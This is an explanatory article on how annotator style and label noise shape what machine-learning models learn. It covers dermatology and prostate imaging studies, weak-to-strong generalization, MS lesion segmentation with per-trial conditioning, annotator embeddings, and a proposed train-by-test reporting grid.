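Some tasks have an answer that doesn't depend on any coder's preferences. A dermatologist can judge from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma, but examining the tissue under a microscope is much more reliable. Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, used both kinds of label for the same 804 images, half melanomas and half harmless moles. They trained identical networks on the dermatologists' majority vote and on the biopsy results, and tested both networks against both sets of labels on 384 of the images, using cross-validation.

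| Training labels | Accuracy against dermatologists | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

The network trained on biopsies was almost 10 percentage points more accurate about cancer, so the source closer to the facts was the better training coder. But it was about 10 points worse at predicting what dermatologists would say. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani would expect this pattern if the biopsy were simply another coder. The biopsy does, however, give us a reason to care more about accuracy on cancer than about agreement with dermatologists.

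Each network learned a pattern that the other lacked, so the dermatologists must also have made systematic mistakes. If their errors had been random, a network trained on their votes would have tended towards the biopsy result, and the two networks would have behaved alike, although one had noisier training data.

The dermatologists' majority was right on 250 of the 384 test images, or 65.1 per cent. The network trained on their votes was right on 64.2 per cent, although its answer differed from the majority's on a quarter of the images. On those images it was therefore right only about half the time, correcting about as many mistakes as it introduced.

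All of these lesions had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, so both the doctors and the networks would probably do better on ordinary moles. The gap between the two kinds of label might also be smaller there.

*Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for prostate scans, with a complication. The researchers trained four kinds of network on MRI scans of 75 men who later had their prostates removed. Radiologists had outlined tumours on the scans. A pathologist had outlined them on slices of the removed tissue, and software then aligned the slices with the scans. A program that grades tissue images, called a "digital pathologist", supplied further labels.

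The radiologists missed some cancers, and their outlines had only about 68 per cent of the volume of the pathology outlines. Networks trained on the radiologists' outlines did worse than those trained on pathology labels, whichever network design the researchers used.

In 40 other surgery patients, the networks trained on the digital pathologist's labels detected the most tumours. That comparison isn't neutral, because the digital pathologist's labels also determined which tumours in the test set counted as aggressive. In a separate group of 275 men who had biopsies, these networks performed about as well as those trained on the human pathologist's outlines. The advantage of examining tissue therefore looks solid, but the digital pathologist's apparent lead over the human one may come partly from the match between its training labels and the test standard.

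### Do learners always copy their supervisor's mistakes?

The dermatologists' network gained nothing overall from departing from its training coders, but some models do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small language models to label training data for larger ones. They first trained the small model on correct answers, then trained the large "student" on the small model's predictions for new examples, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. The performance gap recovered measures how far the student gets from its supervisor's level to that ceiling:

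PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one image experiment, the supervisor was 56.6 per cent accurate and the student 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent. The student recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or about 42 per cent. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

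Even the successful students copied some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of examples and its student agrees with it on 80 per cent, they must share a mistake on at least 10 per cent. Larger students shared fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

Burns and colleagues then kept the supervisor's accuracy the same and changed which examples it got wrong. Students largely ignored random errors and became much more accurate than their labels. When the wrong labels all fell on the longest texts, students quickly learned the pattern. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the text of each question, so copying required no skill. The average share of the performance gap that students recovered fell from about 20 per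 cent to 0.2 per cent.

These results support the earlier account of copying, but they add a condition. If a student has useful prior knowledge, the correct rule may be easier to learn than the supervisor's systematic mistakes, especially with limited training. Burns and colleagues expect that a student that simply fits the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly if it had unlimited data. They also warn that human errors may be particularly easy to imitate for models trained on large amounts of human writing.

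If the supervisor also labels the test set, every supervisor mistake that the student corrects counts as an error, so the score doesn't show the student's gains. Weak-to-strong generalisation experiments measure accuracy against correct answers, not the training coder's labels, so they don't contradict the claim that a model scores higher when the same coder labels the training and test sets.

Later theory has made the distinction between copied and discarded errors more exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that combine a fixed set of features linearly and minimise squared error. In the simplest case, the student splits the supervisor's error e into a part that its features can express, Pe, and a part that they can't. With unlimited data, its own average squared error is

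A + ‖Pe‖²,

where A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. The student inherits the first part of the supervisor's error in full and discards the rest.

The less accurate of two supervisors can therefore be the better teacher. Suppose one has a squared error of 5, of which the student can express only 1, and the other has a squared error of 2, all of which it can express. The first adds 1 to the student's error and the second adds 2. A doctor whose readings vary with patient histories that the model never sees could be like the first supervisor, and a doctor with a consistent but misplaced threshold could be like the second. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data, and a large network can express many more errors than a linear model can.

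How long the student trains also matters. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that when a simple image network has plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose accuracy if training continues. Burns and colleagues had seen the same thing in practice. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training, and finds that the quality of the supervisor limits the student.

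Under favourable conditions, a student can improve greatly on its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that a student's error can shrink as the square of its teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

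Another line of theory links a student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher, or misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises the result as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The remainder ε matters because a model can disagree with its teacher without improving on it. The skin-cancer network differs from the models in these proofs, but it shows this problem. It disagreed with the dermatologists on a quarter of the images and was no more accurate than they were.

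Teachers with a systematic bias are the case closest to annotation style. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers that rely on misleading clues, such as features tied to a demographic group. It proposes training the student again on the examples it is most confident about. This can help only if the student is more confident when it is right, but a student that has thoroughly learned its teacher's bias may also be confident in its wrong answers.

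### When the authority can be wrong

Marcheggiani and Sebastiani define whoever labels the test set as authoritative, which works well when a program is meant to reproduce one person's decisions. A lawyer who must certify a set of documents needs a program that selects the documents that lawyer would select. The Rome radiologists' choice of where a passage ends is similar, because no further fact could show that one of them was mistaken.

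Even then, the test labels have to be that person's considered judgements. In the TREC Legal Track, many were reviewers' judgements that nobody had challenged. According to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack attribute most inconsistent judgements to human error, while others think relevance is inherently fuzzy. If Grossman and Cormack are right, asking the authority to look again will correct much of the test set, but if relevance is fuzzy, the authority may also give a different answer the second time.

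The definition is misleading when a label can be checked against something other than the coder's judgment. In one task, Snow and colleagues asked workers what "president" meant in 177 passages. The majority disagreed with the expert label only once, by nine votes to one. The passage was about the Egyptian president, but the expert label was for the head of a company. The definition makes the expert label authoritative, so a model that gave the right answer would have lost a point.

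One wrong label in 177 hardly affects a score, but the dermatologists' errors would lead a hospital to choose the wrong program. The network trained on dermatologists' labels scores 75.0 per cent against the dermatologists' majority vote, while the network trained on biopsy results scores 64.5 per cent. When both are tested against biopsy results, the dermatologist-trained network misdiagnoses 36 per cent of the lesions and the biopsy-trained network 26 per cent.

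Collecting more opinions of the same kind wouldn't expose this problem, because the dermatologists shared many of their mistakes. Li and Cai prove a related result for their linear students. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical answers but the best way to combine those answers differs. However much unlabelled data a developer has, they can tell which situation they are in only by checking some of the answers against the facts.

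## Telling the model whose labels it is learning

In the severity task, no single cut-off fits both coder A and coder B. If a developer trains one model on both coders' labels and tags each example with the coder's ID, the model can use a cut-off of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, which produces no errors against either coder's labels.

Researchers can use this to test whether style caused a loss in accuracy. The code holds no information about the items, so if adding it recovers the lost accuracy, the cause was a consistent difference in how the coders label. Errors from random slips would remain. The test works only if the code identifies nothing but the coder. The worker IDs in Geva and colleagues' experiment did not meet this condition, because the workers had also written the questions.

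### One network for six trials

Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Generalization*, gave this kind of information to a network that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions. Their brain scans came from six clinical trials, two for each of three forms of the disease: relapsing-remitting (RRMS), secondary progressive (SPMS) and primary progressive (PPMS). For every trial, experts at an outside company had corrected the output of automatic software, but the software had changed between trials, so a "style" here belongs to a trial's whole labelling process. Each trial had used about 80 scanners, and the researchers processed all the scans the same way, which made the trials' images nearly indistinguishable in brightness.

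The network passes a scan through a series of layers, and each layer produces many channels, which are maps of where some pattern occurs. A standard step called instance normalisation rescales every channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Nichyporuk and colleagues gave each trial s its own scale γ_s and shift β_s:

CIN(z) = γ_s (z − μ(z)) / σ(z) + β_s.

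Here z is a channel's values, and μ(z) and σ(z) are their mean and standard deviation. Each scale γ_s starts at 1 and each shift β_s at 0, and only scans from trial s change them. All the other weights are shared and are trained on every scan.

In a channel with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 12 becomes 1 after normalisation. A trial with a scale of 1.5 and a shift of 0.2 then turns that 1 into 1.7. If the channel responded to the faint edges of lesions, the larger value could lead the network to mark more of the edge for that trial. A user can choose any trial's scales and shifts for any scan, so one network can draw six versions of the same outline.

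The researchers took 390 patients from each trial and used 60 per cent of them for training. The table gives Dice scores on test patients from each trial. Its last column gives the conditioned network's lowest score when it used another trial's scales and shifts.

| Test trial | Trained on this trial alone | All six pooled | All six, conditioned | Conditioned on the wrong trial (lowest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
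| RRMS-A | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.787 | 0.694 |
| RRMS-B | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.789 | 0.699 |
| SPMS-A | 0.782 | 0.756 | 0.788 | 0.690 |
| SPMS-B | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.737 | 0.682 |
| PPMS-A | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.709 | 0.650 |
| PPMS-B | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.667 |

Pooling made the training set six times as large but lowered the score on five of the six trials. With the trial's identity added as an input, the pooled network scored higher than the single-trial networks on every trial, but only by 0.002 to 0.010. The extra scans therefore helped little even when the network could distinguish the annotation styles.

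The wrong-trial scores are stronger evidence, because only the scales and shifts change while the scans, test outlines and shared weights stay the same. Changing them alone lowers the scores by 0.055 to 0.098. However, the trials had different patients, so a trial's scales and shifts could reflect its patients as well as its labelling.

### Separating labelling from patients

Nichyporuk and colleagues compared the learned parameters to see which trials had similar styles. In each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between two trials' shifts, and between their scales after subtracting the starting value of 1. A similarity of 1 means training moved the two trials' parameters in the same direction, and −1 means it moved them in opposite directions.

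RRMS-A, RRMS-B and SPMS-A formed one group. SPMS-B and PPMS-A formed another, with PPMS-B loosely attached to it. The groups matched the versions of the company's labelling process rather than the forms of the disease, so differences between patients are unlikely to explain them.

Knowing the groups was useful even without conditioning. Unconditioned networks trained on all the trials in a group scored 0.792, 0.794 and 0.792 on the three trials of the larger group and 0.735 and 0.714 on SPMS-B and PPMS-A. They scored higher than single-trial networks in all five cases and higher than the conditioned network in four.

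Training and test labels can come from different sources without lowering the score, provided their styles are nearly the same. When the researchers tested every single-trial network on every trial, scores fell by as much as 0.12 if the network and the test trial came from different groups. But on three of the six trials, the best network had been trained on another trial in the same group. For example, the network trained on SPMS-B scored 0.709 against PPMS-A's outlines, while PPMS-A's own network scored 0.699.

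A further experiment ruled out differences between patients as the cause. The researchers took 500 patients from SPMS-A alone and, for half of them, deleted every lesion of 10 voxels or fewer from the outlines. They then trained a conditioned network on both halves and tested it against unaltered outlines. Its F1 for detecting small lesions was 0.784 with the parameters for complete outlines and 0.496 with those for altered outlines. The two halves came from the same trial and differed systematically only in the deleted lesions, so the network must have learned from the labels to leave out small lesions.

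The change barely affected its Dice score, which was 0.854 with one set of parameters and 0.850 with the other, because small lesions contain few voxels. The change would matter a great deal to a hospital that counts lesions, but a comparison based on Dice alone would miss it.

When a rater's habit depends on what the scan shows, the network may be able to infer the style without a code. Nichyporuk and colleagues imagined a rater who outlines T2 lesions carelessly when a patient also has lesions that take up the contrast agent gadolinium, because the gadolinium lesions already indicate that treatment has failed. They simulated this by enlarging the outlines for such patients, about 34 per cent of the total. On the other patients, whose outlines were unchanged, an ordinary network scored 0.659, while a network with an extra component that summarised the whole scan and set the scales and shifts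 accordingly scored 0.762.

### Why aligning the images doesn't help

When a model does badly at a new hospital, a common remedy is to train it until its internal features no longer reveal which hospital a scan came from. This can correct for differences between scanners but not for differences between coders, because the network still gives only one output for each image. If two coders would outline the same image differently, that output can match at most one of them.

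In the severity task, A and B label items from the same distribution, so there is nothing to align, but no single rule can match both sets of labels. Alignment can even make matters worse. If scans carry traces of the hospital they came from, a network could use those traces to infer which labeling style to produce, but alignment removes them.

Nichyporuk and colleagues make this argument in general terms, and their data fit it. The images were already nearly uniform across trials, yet the losses between style groups remained.

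### Coder embeddings in text classification

Text datasets often have hundreds of coders, too many to train a separate model for each. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, instead gave every annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. The model adds it to the vector it uses to classify the text, with a weight

α = (W_s E_s) · (W_a E_a),

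where E_s represents the sentence, E_a the annotator, and W_s and W_a are learned matrices. Because the weight depends on the sentence, an annotator's habits can matter for some texts and not for others. The researchers also tried a second kind of embedding, which averages learned vectors for the labels that the annotator gave to other texts.

They tested both on existing datasets, predicting the label that a particular annotator gave. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions by BERT with the annotator embedding.

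| Dataset | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, with embedding | New annotators, text only | New annotators, with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.1 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Emotions | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Speaker commitment | 40.8 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

For known annotators, the embedding raised accuracy by 13 points on sentiment and by less than 1 point on offensive tweets. The annotators had not written the texts, so the gains measure how much of their disagreement was regular enough to learn. The way the developer supplies the annotator's identity also matters, since putting the annotator's ID in front of the text lowered BERT's accuracy on sentiment to 39.2 per cent.

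The gains disappeared with new annotators, for whom the model had no trained embeddings. The text-only model did about equally well on known and new annotators in four of the five datasets. As with the pooled reward models, this similar performance doesn't mean that the annotators judged alike.

*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) uses the annotator's identity to change the model's weights. A small network, the hypernetwork, takes an annotator's ID and a layer's number and generates two narrow matrices, A and B. The layer then uses W + BA in place of its original weights W. Training updates only the hypernetwork, so it adjusts about 5.6 million parameters instead of about 125 million.

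Averaged over annotators, the hypernetwork had a higher F1 than AART, an embedding model from 2024, on offensive tweets (70.2 against 69.7) and toxicity (73.8 against 71.1). On irony it scored 53.2, below both AART (59.7) and a model trained on majority labels (58.6). The hypernetwork also seems to beat Deng and colleagues' method on offensive tweets, with 80.1 per cent accuracy against 75.1, but the researchers copied the 75.1 figure from the 2023 paper, which used a different data split.

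Such methods predict some coders' labels more accurately than others'. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. Squared error, which can be at most 1, rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference.

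Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret this as a bias against people with unpopular opinions. That may be part of it, but their measure of disagreement also includes random slips, which no algorithm can predict. Repeated labels from the same annotators would help separate the two explanations.

### Adapting to a new coder from a few labels

An ID doesn't help with a coder who wasn't in the training data, but a few of that person's labels may. Nichyporuk and colleagues tested this by training on SPMS-B and RRMS-A and treating SPMS-A as a new trial. They kept the shared weights fixed and adjusted only the scales and shifts, using 10 labelled scans.

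Before any adjustment, the conditioned network scored 0.763 on the new trial with SPMS-B's parameters and 0.806 with RRMS-A's. Adjustment raised the score to 0.834. The same adjustment raised the score of a network trained on the two original trials without conditioning from 0.774 to 0.819. However, the adjustment relied on more than 10 labelled scans, because the researchers used another 100 from the new trial for validation.

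More than half of the improvement from 0.763 to 0.834 came from choosing the more suitable of two existing styles. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, rely on such a choice alone. They trained a network on podcast recordings to predict how 1,998 annotators had rated each speaker's emotion, with a separate output layer, called a head, for every annotator. For a new person, they run all 1,998 heads on a few recordings that person has rated, pick the head that agrees best with those ratings, and use it without further training.

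They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical ratings and falls if two sets of ratings differ in average, spread or order. The average of all 1,998 heads is a fair baseline because it requires no labels from the new person. For ratings of energy, the chosen head scored 0.415 on one new dataset and 0.367 on another, compared with 0.369 and 0.293 for the baseline. For ratings of how positive the speaker sounded, it scored 0.329 and 0.458, compared with 0.333 and 0.446, so matching gained almost nothing. On two of their three datasets, a model fine-tuned on the new dataset's average ratings predicted individuals' ratings of positivity better than the chosen heads did.

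About 15 to 20 ratings per person worked nearly as well as using all the available ratings. The choice of the best of 1,998 heads was fairly stable, though with so few ratings it could easily have come down to luck. Over 30 repetitions, it varied about as much as a random pick among five to seven equally likely heads would. Some of that stability may exist only because the repetitions shared many recordings.

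### Whose style to produce for everyone else

A model conditioned on coder identity needs a coder to imitate, but most users never supplied labels. For these users, developers can have the model predict labels in one coder's style, the majority label or a distribution of labels.

Using one coder's style makes sense when the output has a definite purpose. Nichyporuk and colleagues imagine one hospital that counts lesions and another that measures their volume. A third hospital that wants volumes should choose the outlining style meant for measuring volume, even if another style would score higher on some test set. Using a single style also keeps repeated measurements comparable, so a patient's lesions don't appear to grow just because the software switched to another coder's style. The drawback is that the user inherits one source's habits.

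The majority label suits questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. Plank (2022), who gives these examples in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, considers it a poor choice for asking whether a comment is toxic, where several answers can be reasonable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in a statistical model that separates what a coder believes the right label to be from how reliably the coder expresses that belief. If coders differ only in reliability, they share one truth and voting helps to recover it, but if their beliefs differ, voting only picks the most common belief. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, add that a vote can go against the experts when they are outnumbered.

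A distribution of labels preserves the disagreement between annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with separate tasks for predicting distributions and individual annotators' labels. In one example, four annotators rated from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is not close to any of their ratings, and no rating has a majority.

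*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on a single label for such items forces a model to express false confidence. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that, on a deliberately ambiguous image dataset, replacing the majority label with the full distribution of labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points beyond the effect of correcting the original labels.

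Suppose coders A, B and C in the severity task have cut-offs at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a new user, D, would put the cut-off at 0.68. A's style would be wrong for D on 18 per cent of items, B's on 8 per cent and C's on 2 per cent. The majority label follows B's cut-off, so it would also be wrong on 8 per cent. A distribution doesn't settle any disputed item, but D could see from it that the coders disagree between 0.5 and 0.7, and could correct every error by checking that fifth of the items.

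A predicted distribution can falsely reassure a user, though, because it describes the people who labelled the training data, and they may not resemble the people who use the model. The model predicts unanimous agreement that items between 0.7 and 0.8 are positive, but a user with a cut-off at 0.8 would call all of them negative.

Xu and Jurgens call the decision to model disagreement value-laden. They also find that most studies of fairness in this field report differences between groups without saying what a fair result would be. Predicting labels more accurately won't settle whose judgement a content filter should follow.

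Developers can at least postpone the choice by keeping individual labels, which can be turned into a distribution or a majority vote but can't be recovered from either. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a competition entry in which language models predicted each annotator's label from examples of that person's earlier labels, and the predictions were then combined into a distribution. Plank urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset.

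### A grid for reporting results

Most experiments on matching are harder to interpret because they don't vary both the training coder and the test coder on the same images. Nichyporuk and colleagues tested every single-trial network on every trial, but each scan had only one set of outlines, so they couldn't measure how often the labelling processes agreed on the same scan. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) scores the same predictions against each of six raters and against their consensus, which shows the effect of changing the test coder but not the training coder. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) varies both, and each of its four single-rater networks did best on the labels of the rater it was trained on.

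For a complete report, researchers would train a separate model on each coder's labels for the same items, then test every model against every coder's labels on a second shared set. They would also report how well the coders agree with one another and with their own repeated labels, and include coders who supplied no training data.

The grid below shows the percentage of matching labels in the severity task, calculated assuming unlimited data and an algorithm that learns each coder's most likely label. Coders A, B and D label consistently, but C now flips 10 per cent of labels at random. D is the unseen coder.

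| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A | 100 | 90 | 74 | 82 |
| Model trained on B | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Model trained on C | 80 | 90 | 90 | 98 |
| Model trained on all three, no coder code | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Model trained on all three, best coder code | 100 | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Coder A's own labels | 100 | 90 | 74 | 82 |
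| Coder B's own labels | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Coder C's own labels | 74 | 82 | 82 | 88 |

Comparing scores down a column, rather than across a row, measures the effect of matching the training coder to the test coder. Against C's labels, the model trained on C scores 90 and the other single-coder models score 74 and 82, so training on a different coder lowers the score by 8 to 16 points.

Comparing a model with its own coder shows how much of the coders' disagreement is random. The model trained on A agrees with B on 90 per cent of items, as often as A does, so A and B disagree only because of style. The model trained on C also agrees with B on 90 per cent, but C agrees with B on only 82 per cent because of slips that the model didn't copy. C's self-agreement of 82 per cent, in the column for tests on C, confirms that C is erratic.

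Adding each coder's code to the pooled model raises its score against A from 90 to 100 and against C from 82 to 90. Nothing else differs between the two pooled models, so style accounts for both gains. D has no code, so the developer would use a few of D's labels to find the closest coder, which is C. Giving the model C's code would then raise the score against D from 92 to 98.

A developer who reported only the pooled model without a code would find an average of 91 per cent on the three known coders and 92 per cent on D, and might conclude that it doesn't matter who labels the data. With real data, the unseen column should include several people, because a single newcomer may happen to judge like one of the training coders, as D does.
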